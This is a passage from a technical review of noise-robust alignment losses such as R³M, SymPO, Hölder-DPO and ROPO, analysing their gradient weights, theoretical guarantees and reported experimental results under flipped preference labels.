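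FA-DPO works very well under the noise that Xu and colleagues designed it for. To produce this noise, they drew a random logistic model of the same general kind and flipped the label of every pair whose flip probability under that model was above 0.8. With Pythia-1B on HH Golden at 40% flips, FA-DPO ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 58.6% for DPO, and its win rate over the starting model was 78.6%, compared with 26.9% for DPO. On UltraFeedback at 40% flips, FA-DPO's win rate was 68.5% against DPO's 56.1% with Llama-3.1-8B, and 59.0% against 35.4% with Mistral-7B. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, the gain in win rate was smaller (69.8% against 64.4%), and there was no gain without added flips (66.9% against 67.0%).

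These tests are close to a best case for FA-DPO. The simulated flips follow a rule that a logistic regression can learn, and in the published example its predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. Xu and colleagues handicapped their method by giving it only the length features, but plots of the learned noise show that length still predicted the flips closely. Annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be so regular. Zhang and colleagues also found that length is a common cause of sincere disagreement. If people want brevity in long answers and detail in short ones, a flip model that uses only length could wrongly classify the first preference as reversed labels, and FA-DPO would then train the policy to do the opposite of what those people wanted.

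## Losses that limit the pull of suspicious labels

When a policy strongly disagrees with a label, either the policy or the label is wrong, and the data seldom show which. DPO moves the policy towards the label in both cases, with a gradient weight σ(−m) that rises towards 1 with stronger disagreement. R³M, SymPO and Hölder-DPO all weaken this pull, and none of them requires the flip rate ε. R³M caps the weight, while in SymPO and Hölder-DPO it eventually falls back to zero as the disagreement grows.

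### R³M: a ceiling on the weight

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each pair its own offset δ, which stands for a possible annotator error on that pair. They developed the method for reward models and then extended it to DPO, where the loss on one pair becomes

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

A positive offset lowers the loss on a label that contradicts the policy, so that label changes the policy less. The second term, an ℓ1 penalty, keeps most offsets at exactly zero, which suits a dataset with few wrong labels.

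The best offset for a given margin has a simple formula. Raising δ lowers the first term at the rate σ(−(m + δ)) and raises the penalty at the rate λ, so it pays only while σ(−(m + δ)) is above λ. If σ(−m) is already below λ, the offset stays at zero and the pair has its usual DPO weight. Otherwise δ grows until σ(−(m + δ)) = λ, which happens at δ = log(1/λ − 1) − m. The gradient weight is σ(−(m + δ)), so in both cases

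weight = min(σ(−m), λ).

In their language experiments, Bukharin and colleagues set a high ceiling, with λ between 0.65 and 0.85. At λ = 0.75, the ceiling affects only pairs with margins below −1.1. With one label in ten reversed, it moves DPO's stopping point only from a margin of 2.2 to 2.4. A lower λ would have a larger effect, but any value below 0.5 would also reduce the weight of every pair at the start of training, when all margins are zero.

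The guarantee for R³M assumes a finite table of D rewards, one for each combination of prompt and response, and allows the s wrong labels to fall anywhere among the n labels. With high probability, the squared error of the learned rewards, measured along the directions in which the data vary, is at most a constant times (s + D)/n. As the dataset grows, this bound approaches zero only if the share of wrong labels does too. If that share stays at 1%, the bound never falls below about 2.6, because the constant multiplying s/n is at least 256.

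The theorem also gives no reason to prefer R³M to ordinary training. It sets the penalty to a value that corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. Since σ(−m) is always below 1, every offset is then zero and R³M is identical to fitting an ordinary reward model, so the bound also holds for ordinary training.

The evidence for R³M is therefore experimental. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on HH-RLHF dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts, without flipping any labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's on 800 prompts per task. R³M had a win rate of 64.1% on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries, against 59.9% and 57.7% for DPO. A simpler method, which trains with DPO, drops the low-margin pairs and trains again, reached 62.6% on summaries but only 55.1% on dialogue, and used twice the compute. R³M also scored higher than DPO on data with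 some labels flipped at random.

The ceiling seems to have changed training on the dialogue data too little to explain the four-point gain there. R³M gave a positive offset to only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs, compared with 10.8% of the summary pairs, and with λ at 0.75 or more it cut the weight of pairs with a positive offset by at most a quarter. Chance may explain part of the gain, since the sampling error on 800 prompts is nearly two points for each win rate.

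Bukharin and colleagues ran a harsher test on simulated robots, reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in reward. They scored each result as a fraction of what training on the true reward achieves. With 12.5% of labels reversed, a four-legged walker scored 0.82 with R³M and 0.75 with the ordinary loss. With 25% reversed, the scores fell to 0.26 and 0.21, so R³M did little to prevent the drop.

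### SymPO: losses that random flips cannot tilt

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replace DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one, meaning a loss ℓ for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every z. They call the resulting method SymPO and test two versions:

- The sigmoid loss is ℓ(m) = σ(−m). Its gradient weight is σ(m)σ(−m), which peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and shrinks in both directions.
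- The ramp loss falls in a straight line from 1 at m = −1 to 0 at m = 1 and is flat elsewhere. Its weight is 0.5 between those margins and zero outside them.

Symmetry makes the effect of random flips easy to calculate. Let m be the margin measured in the direction of the clean label. A flip changes the loss from ℓ(m) to ℓ(−m), so the average loss on the pair is

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)

= (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε (K − ℓ(m))

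= (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK.

If ε is below one half, the average noisy loss is the average clean loss multiplied by a positive number, 1 − 2ε, plus a constant. The same policy therefore minimizes both losses for any such ε. rDPO achieves the same result for the logistic loss, but only by including ε in the formula.

The proof works only if ε is the same for every pair, because otherwise the factor 1 − 2ε cannot be moved outside the average. It also applies only to averages, which in effect means an unlimited dataset. At ε = 0.4 the useful part of the loss shrinks to a fifth of its clean size, so chance imbalances in a finite dataset matter more.

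Nishimori and colleagues use this invariance to derive a result about policy improvement. They assume a finite set of responses, any two of which can appear together in the data, and a reference policy that gives each response nonzero probability. They also assume that most people prefer the response with the higher true reward. With unlimited data, the policy that minimises a symmetric loss then has a larger ratio π/π_ref for responses with higher true reward. Its gain in expected reward over the reference policy equals the covariance between the true reward and this ratio, which is positive when the two rise together. Under these assumptions, the result guarantees some improvement over the starting model, but it does not bound the suboptimality gap or the number of pairs needed.

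SymPO gives up information about the strength of preferences in exchange for this robustness. If 60% of people prefer one response, the average loss is 0.6ℓ(m) + 0.4ℓ(−m) = 0.2ℓ(m) + 0.4K, which has the same minimiser as the loss for a unanimous preference. DPO would stop increasing the margin at 0.4, whereas the ramp loss increases it to 1 and the sigmoid loss increases it indefinitely, with a shrinking gradient. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses recover the order of the rewards but not their size.

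They also claim that the theory covers an annotator who favours one model's responses regardless of quality. Swapping the two responses in a pair and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged, so they merge the error rates in the two directions into a single average rate. Merging the rates works for a bias towards whichever response appears first, provided the order is random, but not for their own example of an annotator who favours GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. Suppose 20% of readers prefer GPT-4's answer to some prompt, and the bias reverses 40% of the labels that should go against GPT-4. Then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% of the labels favour GPT-4's answer, and a symmetric loss trains the policy towards it even though most readers prefer the other answer.

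The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 20,000 pairs from each of HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with 0 to 40% of labels flipped at random. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's responses with reference responses on 1,024 prompts. The table shows win rates in per cent. rDPO was given the true flip rate.

| Method | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
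|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss outperformed DPO throughout. Its lead grew from 1.3 points with no added label flips to 2.5 points at 40% flips on HH-RLHF, and from 3.0 to 5.2 on UltraFeedback. Roughly half the lead at 40% was therefore present without added flips, and may come from noise in the original labels or from the loss's gentler treatment of large margins. ROPO's loss, which adds the sigmoid loss to DPO's as a regulariser, came close to SymPO when Nishimori and colleagues tested it without the rest of ROPO.

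A smaller test, on pairs of handwritten digits where the larger digit had the higher reward, showed a wider gap between the two losses. With 40% of labels flipped, a reward model trained with the sigmoid loss ranked 68.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 58.3% for one trained with the logistic loss. Without flips, the figures were 91.2% and 89.8%. Flips reduced the sigmoid model's accuracy on 10,000 pairs even though they do not change the minimiser of its loss.

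### Hölder-DPO: vanishing influence

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, build Hölder-DPO by replacing the logarithm in DPO's loss with powers of p = σ(m), the probability that the policy assigns to the observed label:

loss = −(1 + k) p^k + k p^(k+1).

The exponent k is 2 in the main experiments. This loss levels off as p approaches zero, and its gradient weight is k(k + 1) σ(m)^k σ(−m)².

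Hölder-DPO's guarantee uses the influence function from robust statistics, which measures how fast the trained parameters move when a tiny share of wrong labels enters a clean dataset. To a first approximation, this speed is the average gradient on the wrong labels, evaluated at the clean solution and divided by the curvature of the loss there. When labels are reversed on pairs where one response is clearly better, the clean policy's margin m on the reversed label goes to minus infinity as the true gap between the responses grows. DPO's weight on these labels goes to 1, so they keep a fixed influence on the parameters. Hölder-DPO's weight contains the factor σ(m)^k, which goes to zero, so their influence also goes to zero, a property statisticians call redescending.

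Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, cDPO, rDPO, IPO and Dr. DPO (a distributionally robust method) lack the property, and describe Hölder-DPO as the first alignment loss to have it. The sigmoid and ramp losses in SymPO have it too. At its default setting of k = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss is also exactly symmetric, meaning that its values at m and −m always add up to −1. The argument about random flips therefore applies to it at that setting, although the loss was derived differently.

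The influence argument is weaker than the phrase "provably robust" suggests, because it covers only an infinitesimal share of wrong labels and an infinitely large margin. At a margin of −1, a wrong label still has a weight of 0.23, more than half its weight at the start of training. The theorem also doesn't bound the suboptimality gap.

Hölder-DPO can also estimate what share of the labels is wrong. If training has successfully ignored the wrong labels, the model fits only the clean part of the data, and a scale factor fitted afterwards should equal the clean share. In practice the estimate is

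share of wrong labels = 1 − (average of p) × (sum of p^k) / (sum of p^(k+1)).

Suppose the policy assigns p = 1 to 900 correct labels and p = 0 to 100 wrong ones. The average p is 0.9, the two sums are equal, and the estimate is correctly 10%. The developer then sorts the pairs by p and treats the lowest 10% as mislabelled.

The estimate assumes that wrong labels have a probability near zero under the clean model, which is false for pairs where the choice is close. Suppose a dataset has no wrong labels, and the policy assigns p = 0.95 to half the labels and p = 0.55 to the other half because those choices were close. With k = 2, the formula gives an estimate of 12% wrong labels, because it partly measures how much the policy's confidence varies from pair to pair.

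### How well Hölder-DPO finds wrong labels

Fujisawa and colleagues first repeated the film-review test that Chowdhury and colleagues had used for rDPO. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. Its estimate of the share of wrong labels was accurate at flip rates up to 20% and too low at higher rates.

When 40% of the labels were flipped, the results depended heavily on k. With k = 2, the estimated flip rate was 24%, and 93% of the flagged pairs had reversed labels, so the method found about 55% of the reversals. With k = 6, the estimate was 41%, but only 83% of the flagged pairs were reversals. With k = 8, the estimate rose to 44%. Someone who does not know the true rate cannot tell which estimate to trust.

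They then trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2 (under 3 billion parameters) on HH Golden, the cleaned-up dataset that Xu and colleagues also used. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both models and identified the flipped labels almost perfectly. Detection is probably easier on this dataset than on others, because GPT-4 wrote many of the preferred responses and a model can learn to recognise its style. On OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40% of the labels flipped, Hölder-DPO's win rate was 63.1% with Ministral-8B and 64.7% with NeMo-12B, compared with 60.6% and 62.0% for Dr. DPO, which came second, and 58.0% and 60.2% for DPO.

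On the original HH-RLHF labels, Hölder-DPO with Phi-2 estimated that about 25% were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs raised the win rate of every method tested, and plain DPO on the remaining pairs did better than Hölder-DPO on the full dataset. The method may therefore be more useful for cleaning data than for training. But when Fujisawa and colleagues read the flagged pairs, they often found prompts that a model should refuse, where both responses supplied the information. Deleting these pairs may help the model, but their labels are more inconsistent than reversed, so the 25% estimate does not measure how many labels were flipped.

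### One pair at margin −4

Suppose the policy favours the labelled loser by a margin of 4. For each loss, the table gives this pair's gradient weight, its weight at the start of training, and its weight if the label were reversed.

| Method | Gradient weight | Start of training (m = 0) | Label contradicts policy (m = −4) | Label agrees with policy (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
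| R³M, λ = 0.75 | min(σ(−m), λ) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.018 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | σ(m)σ(−m) | 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| SymPO, ramp | 0.5 if −1 < m < 1, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO, k = 2 | 6σ(m)²σ(−m)² | 0.38 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

If the policy is right about this kind of pair, one reversed label outweighs 55 correct ones under DPO and 42 under R³M. Under SymPO and Hölder-DPO at k = 2, a reversed label never has more weight than a correct one on a similar pair, so the more common label determines the direction of training at every margin. These ratios matter more than the size of the weights, since a developer can compensate for uniformly smaller weights with a higher learning rate. The losses are similar while margins are small, so a short or cautious training run may show hardly any difference between them.

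### When the label is right and the policy is wrong

A margin of −4 can also mean that the label is a correct exception to a rule the policy has learnt too broadly. For example, a policy that has learnt to favour detailed answers may be trained on a medical question where the short answer, "see a doctor today", is right. DPO gives the correct label a weight of 0.98 and soon learns the exception. Hölder-DPO gives it about 1/200 of the weight it had at the start of training. All three methods set a label's weight from its margin alone, so they cannot distinguish an exception from a mistake with the same margin.

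The order of learning matters for the same reason. Every margin starts at zero, so an exception has substantial weight at first and loses it once the policy learns the general pattern. If 60% of the labels on some technical subject are wrong, the policy learns the wrong answers first, and the correct labels then lose their influence. DPO would also favour the wrong answers, but its margin would stop growing at 0.4, whereas the sigmoid loss and Hölder-DPO have no such stopping point.

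Bukharin and colleagues accept part of this objection. Where the true reward changes abruptly between similar responses, R³M may treat correct labels as outliers and stop learning from them, though they expect better learning elsewhere to make up for the loss. That trade is reasonable for a summariser but poor if the abrupt changes are safety rules. Fujisawa and colleagues say that their method takes the majority view as the target and treats minority views as noise. They consider this suitable for removing toxic language or following instructions but potentially harmful for questions of opinion, where they recommend methods that protect under-represented groups. Nishimori and colleagues leave flip rates that vary between pairs to future work, and note that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses than distinct ones.

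The experiments give little evidence about how often these losses discard correct labels on hard pairs. The main language tests added flips at random, to easy and hard pairs alike, and the film-review dataset excluded pairs with nearly equal rewards. Even on that dataset, 7% of the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged at k = 2 had correct labels, and 17% did at k = 6.

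## ROPO: alternating between training and discarding suspect pairs

R³M, SymPO and Hölder-DPO keep every pair in the dataset and change only how strongly each one affects the policy. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also discards pairs. It alternates between training the policy and removing the pairs with the highest loss, without a reward model or any other outside check on the labels. The method has a convergence proof and a theorem about random label flips, but neither shows that the discarded pairs are the mislabelled ones, so the evidence for ROPO is mostly experimental.

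### One problem with two sets of unknowns

ROPO gives each of the n pairs a weight w between 0 and 1, and chooses the policy and the weights together:

minimise (1/n) × sum of (w × loss) over all pairs, subject to sum of w = (1 − ρ)n.

Here ρ is the share of pairs the developer wants to discard, which is 20% in the main experiments. Without the constraint on the sum, setting every weight to zero would solve the problem.

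The weights can take any value between 0 and 1, but the best ones are always 0 or 1. Suppose one pair has a loss of 0.2 and a weight of 0.6, and another has a loss of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4. Moving 0.4 of weight from the second pair to the first keeps the sum of the weights the same and lowers the total weighted loss by 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. Unless losses are tied, a similar move lowers the total whenever a pair has a partial weight. The optimal weights are therefore 1 for the (1 − ρ)n pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest.

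Solving for both sets of unknowns at once is impractical, so ROPO alternates:

1. Train the policy on the pairs that currently have weight 1.
2. Compute the loss of each pair under the new policy, and discard the share ρ with the highest losses.
3. For each discarded pair, sample three new responses to the same prompt from the current policy, and build one replacement pair from them.

The third step, which Liang and colleagues call robustness-guided rejection sampling, exists because discarding a mislabelled pair can also remove an important prompt. Their example is a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which the filter might drop because someone labelled its responses the wrong way round. ROPO pairs each of the two original responses with each of the three new ones, always treating the original as the winner. This gives six candidate pairs, and ROPO adds the one with the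 lowest loss to the dataset.

No annotator checks the new pair. ROPO labels it by assuming that the original responses are better than the policy's own, which is reasonable when a stronger model wrote the originals but doubtful when both were poor. ROPO also picks the candidate with the lowest loss, which is the one the policy already fits best, so the replacement keeps the prompt in the data but may add little training signal.

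### What the convergence proof covers

Training the policy with the weights fixed does not raise the objective, and neither does choosing the best weights with the policy fixed. Since the objective is also never negative, its value must converge.

The alternation may converge to a bad solution. For example, if six of ten similar pairs have reversed labels, a policy trained with the plain DPO loss (used here to keep the arithmetic simple) learns to give the wrong response a 60% preference. The four correct labels then have a loss of 0.92 each and the six reversed ones 0.51, so a filter that drops the two pairs with the highest loss drops two correct ones. After retraining, the total loss on the remaining eight pairs falls from 4.9 to 4.5. The objective has gone down at every step, as guaranteed, but the share of wrong labels has risen from 60% to 75%.

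Luo and colleagues therefore classify ROPO's guarantee as convergence of the algorithm, not statistical consistency, which would mean that the learned policy approaches the right one as the amount of data grows. The proof also does not show that the result is the best solution to the joint problem, because a different starting point could lead to a different set of discarded pairs and a lower objective.

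Even the narrow claim applies to an idealised version of the method. Real training uses small batches and can raise the loss, and the replacement pairs change the sum that the method minimises. The reference policy may create another gap. When Liang and colleagues measured losses after the second epoch (pass over the data), they used the model from the first epoch as the reference policy. If training does the same, each pair's loss changes between epochs even if the policy does not change.

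### Why DPO's loss is a poor guide to flipped labels

Filtering by loss works only if pairs with wrong labels have higher losses than pairs with correct ones midway through training. Liang and colleagues prove two results suggesting that DPO is badly suited to this filtering.

The first concerns where DPO ends up. Let P* be the true probability that people prefer response A to response B. After random flips at rate ε, a label favours A with probability

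P*(1 − ε) + (1 − P*)ε = P* + (1 − 2P*)ε.

DPO's best policy reproduces the preference frequencies in its training labels, so it also learns any distortion that noise adds to them. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, a true preference probability P* shifts toward ½ by 2ε × |P* − ½|. The shift is zero for an even split and largest for a unanimous preference. At ε = 0.2, a 90% preference becomes 74%.

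The second result is about the path there. Compare a pair whose label agrees with the majority and a pair whose label a flip has turned against it. DPO is sure to give the second a higher loss only if the policy's preference probabilities are within some tolerance of their final values. If the majorities on the two pairs are P₁ and P₂, the tolerance is

(1 − 2ε)/2 × (P₁ + P₂ − 1).

Liang and colleagues work through an example with ε = 0.3 and 60% majorities on both pairs. The tolerance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The fully trained policy gives the majority response a probability of 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the loss is −log 0.54 = 0.62 for the correct label and −log 0.46 = 0.78 for the flipped one. If the policy is still 0.04 short on both pairs, it gives every response a probability of 0.50, and the losses are equal. A policy halfway through training can easily be that far off.

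The example also has a harder problem, which no choice of loss can solve. The theorem treats the majority label as the correct one, but when P* is 0.6, four in ten labels favour the other response before any flips. Of 100 labels on such pairs, 18 are majority labels that a flip has reversed and 28 are unflipped minority labels. Both kinds contradict the majority, and on similar pairs they have the same loss. Another 12 are minority labels that flips have turned into majority ones, so they look clean. A filter that removed every label against the majority would therefore discard 46 labels, only 39% of them flips.

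Luo and colleagues show a limit on how well any method can detect flipped labels. Even if the true preference probabilities are known, when a label is as likely to be flipped as not and each pair has one annotation, the best possible test for a flip is wrong 40% of the time on pairs where 60% of people prefer the same response. They also show that identifying every flip in a large dataset requires the true margins to grow like the logarithm of the number of pairs, which is about 11 for 60,000 pairs. At a margin of 11, people would disagree about once in 60,000 comparisons.

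### The added term

To make the loss more tolerant of flips, Liang and colleagues add a second term to it:

ROPO loss = 4α/(1 + α)² × [ −log σ(m) + α σ(−m) ].

The first term is the DPO loss, and the second is the sigmoid loss that SymPO later used on its own. α, which is 14 in the main experiments, controls how much the second term dominates. The factor in front only scales the gradient weight so that its largest value is 1.

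That weight is 4α/(1 + α)² × σ(−m)(1 + α σ(m)). With α = 14, it peaks at a margin just below zero and falls to 0.31 at a margin of −4, while a pair at +4 has a weight of 0.07. A reversed label at −4 therefore has about as much weight as five correct ones at +4, compared with 55 under DPO. However negative the margin, the weight never drops below 0.25. ROPO is milder in this respect than SymPO or Hölder-DPO, and a correct label that is an exception to a general pattern keeps some influence unless the filter removes it.

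The noise-tolerance theorem covers the added term alone, and it rests on the same symmetry as SymPO's. Write p for the policy's probability of preferring A. Averaged over honest disagreement and random flips, the added term equals

(1 − 2ε)(1 − 2P*) × p + a constant.

This is linear in p, so its minimum is at p = 1 if most people prefer A and at p = 0 if most prefer B. Label flips at any rate below one half don't move the minimum.

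Like SymPO, ROPO gains robustness but loses information about how strong a preference is. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities might avoid discrimination against minorities. But at α = 14 the DPO term softens the result only a little. With clean labels and a 60% majority, the full ROPO loss is lowest at p = 0.88.

With the DPO loss mixed in, the full loss is also no longer exactly noise-tolerant. With ε = 0.3, the best p for the same pair moves from 0.88 to 0.75. This value still ranks the pair correctly and is further from one half than the 0.54 that DPO would learn.

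### Four points against fifty

The added term separates correct from flipped labels whenever the policy's probabilities are within 50 points of their final values, according to a companion theorem. This tolerance is wider than DPO's four points only because the two are measured from different targets. In the example, DPO's target is 0.54 and the added term's is 1, so both conditions amount to the same requirement, a probability above 0.50.

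The DPO loss, the added term and the full ROPO loss all fall as the margin rises. Given the same policy, they rank the pairs in the same order, so a filter using any of them would discard the same pairs. Any advantage in filtering has to come from training with the ROPO loss, which produces a policy with different margins. Such an advantage is plausible because the full loss has a target of 0.75 in the example where DPO's target is 0.54, so a half-trained policy has far more room for error before it fails to separate the two kinds of label.

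The experiments support this. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR with each loss and counted how many of the 20% of pairs with the highest loss had flipped labels. The share was about 60% for the ROPO-trained model and 34% for the DPO-trained one. Under DPO, the losses of flipped and unflipped pairs also moved closer together from the first epoch to the second, as expected if the model was learning the wrong labels too.

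How much ROPO's filter helped depends on how many labels were flipped, not only on the 60% of discarded pairs that were flips. A flip rate of 20% seems more likely than 40%, because at 40% the DPO-trained model's share of 34% would be worse than picking pairs at random. If the rate was 20%, ROPO's filter removed three-fifths of the flipped pairs and halved their share of the remaining data to 10%, but it also discarded a tenth of the unflipped pairs. Filtering with the DPO-trained model would have left 16.5% of the labels wrong.

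### ROPO against DPO

The main experiments trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets, with 0%, 20% or 40% of labels flipped at random on top of any existing errors. GPT-4 judged the results. For UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison (a set of instructions with responses scored by GPT-4), it compared the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For TL;DR, it compared 500 summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. The table gives percentage win rates from the 2024 version of the study.

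| Model and dataset | DPO, no flips | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | ROPO, no flips | ROPO, 20% | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
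| Llama-2, TL;DR | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

As added label flips rose from none to 40%, ROPO lost at most 3.4 points, while DPO lost between 4 and 22. This stability is the best evidence for the method. rDPO scored above DPO but below ROPO in all six tests at 40% flips, and cDPO usually scored below DPO. The size of ROPO's lead is harder to interpret, because much of it was present before any labels were flipped. On TL;DR, ROPO already led by 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels contain a lot of noise. It could equally mean that the ROPO loss suits summarisation for other reasons, such as its gentler treatment of large margins, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

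With 20% of the labels flipped, further training on TL;DR lowered win rates under DPO and raised them under ROPO. Between the first and third epochs, Llama fell from 42.4% to 39.2% under DPO but rose from 58.4% to 78.0% under ROPO. Mistral fell from 56.8% to 48.6% under DPO and rose from 68.8% to 77.8% under ROPO. At 40% flips, the third epoch of ROPO still added 5 points for Mistral and 8.4 for Llama. Repeated passes usually make a model fit wrong labels more closely, so these continued gains suggest that ROPO limited this effect. But at 20% flips, ROPO already led by 12 to 16 points after one epoch, when the filter had had little chance to remove pairs, so most of that early lead probably comes from the loss.

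Random flips also fit the theorem's assumptions. In the version published at the machine learning conference ICML, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) added four noise settings meant to be closer to practice. ROPO beat every baseline in those settings and under random flips, and its advantage grew with the noise rate. None of the theorems described here covers noise whose rate varies from pair to pair, so these results are experimental support for using ROPO where its theory doesn't apply.

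### Which part does the work

An ablation, in which the researchers add the parts of the method one at a time, used Mistral on UltraFeedback.

| Version | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| ROPO loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| ROPO loss, filtering and replacement pairs | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

Liang and colleagues' results do not support their claim that every component helps and that filtering is the most effective. With 40% of labels flipped, the loss adds 3.7 points, filtering adds 1.7, and the replacement pairs subtract 0.4. At 20%, the loss again contributes more than the other two components combined. Without added flips, the loss alone is 1.4 points worse than DPO, and ROPO matches DPO only once the replacement pairs are added. The DPO figure is the published score of an existing model,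 Zephyr-7B-β, so this comparison mixes two training set-ups. Each win rate, measured on 805 prompts, has a sampling error of about one point, so the smaller differences are hard to trust.

Users must choose ρ, the share of pairs to discard, in advance. Discarding 20% or 30% worked better than discarding 10%, and Liang and colleagues recommend 20%, though they list the fixed ratio as a limitation. If only 5% of labels are wrong, at least three-quarters of the pairs that a 20% filter removes are correctly labelled. If 40% are wrong, even a perfect 20% filter leaves half the errors in the data, so the method also needs a noise-tolerant loss. Results varied little for α between 6 and 30, though dialogue did slightly better with low values and summarisation with high ones.

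### Tests by another group

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared ROPO with DPO on three models trained on UltraFeedback without added flips, using seven sets of test prompts. Here the win rate is measured directly against the DPO-trained model, so 50% means no difference. ROPO averaged 51% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 60% with Phi-2 and 59% with Qwen2.5-7B, but fell below 50% on the HH-RLHF prompts with all three models. Every method trained for one epoch, which leaves little room for repeated filtering, so ROPO may do better with more passes.

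The win rates also vary with the judge. On the small Vicuna test set, Qwen2.5-7B trained with ROPO beat the DPO version 71.9% of the time according to the main judge and 55.0% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the larger AlpacaEval 2 set, the two win rates were closer, at 58.9% and 56.5%.

### What a discarded pair was worth

Cho and colleagues object to filtering because a flipped pair still contains information, which reversing the label would recover. Their method, PLC-DPO, uses the margin to decide how far to trust a label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie. They are right in principle, but the gain depends on how accurately a method can identify the flipped pairs. If 60% of the discarded pairs are flipped, reversing all of them leaves 40% with wrong labels. By the rDPO bound, 25 pairs from such a set are worth about one clean pair, so discarding them loses very little.

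The correct pairs that get discarded are the greater worry, because they are the ones hardest for the policy to learn rather than a random sample. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), which measures difficulty by how close the two responses are in quality, confirms that DPO learns slowly and poorly from 5,000 difficult pairs alone. It still argues for keeping such pairs, citing earlier work in which removing them made DPO-trained models worse on tests of trustworthiness. A softer alternative is to down-weight suspicious pairs instead of dropping them. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) does this with a different measure of suspicion, and found that flipped labels were over-represented among the down-weighted pairs. This supports the premise that a model's behaviour carries some information about which labels are wrong, though a suspicious label can still be correct.

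Filtering also makes the ROPO loss exaggerate majorities more. Suppose 100 similar pairs split 60 to 40 because people sincerely disagree, and the filter removes 20 of the minority labels because they have the highest loss. The majority's share of the remaining labels is then 75%, which the ROPO loss turns into a preference of 97%. Without the filter, the same loss would have given 88%, and plain DPO would have given 60%.

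## RE-PO: estimating how reliable each annotator is during training

ROPO decides whether to keep a pair from its loss alone, so a careless annotator's label gets the same treatment as an expert's. RE-PO (robust enhanced policy optimization; Cao et al., ICLR 2026) also takes the annotator's record into account. If an annotator's labels often contradict the policy, RE-PO lowers that annotator's reliability score and gives all their labels less weight. These scores provably converge to the annotators' true reliabilities, but only if the policy already gives the correct preference probabilities.

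### Estimating error rates without the right answers

The idea comes from medical statistics. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated each observer's error rate from patient records in which observers make mistakes and nobody has the true answer. They used expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure they called "slow but sure", which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current error rates to compute how probable each possible answer is for each patient. The maximisation step uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates.

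In the simplest case, an observer is right with probability η whatever the true answer is, and their vote has weight log(η/(1 − η)). The weight is 2.2 for an observer who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time. One good observer outvotes five poor ones, whose weights add up to 2.0. This is why EM can succeed where majority voting fails. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example of a crowd made up mostly of spammers, where majority voting does not converge to the right answers but the Dawid–Skene estimate does, exponentially fast.

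Dawid and Skene's method compares several people's answers to the same question, but many preference datasets have only one label per pair. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) point out in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that EM rates every worker as perfect in that case, because there are no other labels to contradict theirs. They solved this by training a model on all the labels and using its predictions in place of the true answers. Workers who answer at random then agree with the model less often than careful ones do. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) had already used EM to train a classifier and estimate its annotators' accuracy together, mainly for radiologists' readings of medical images. RE-PO does the same with a language model as the classifier.

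### The two updates

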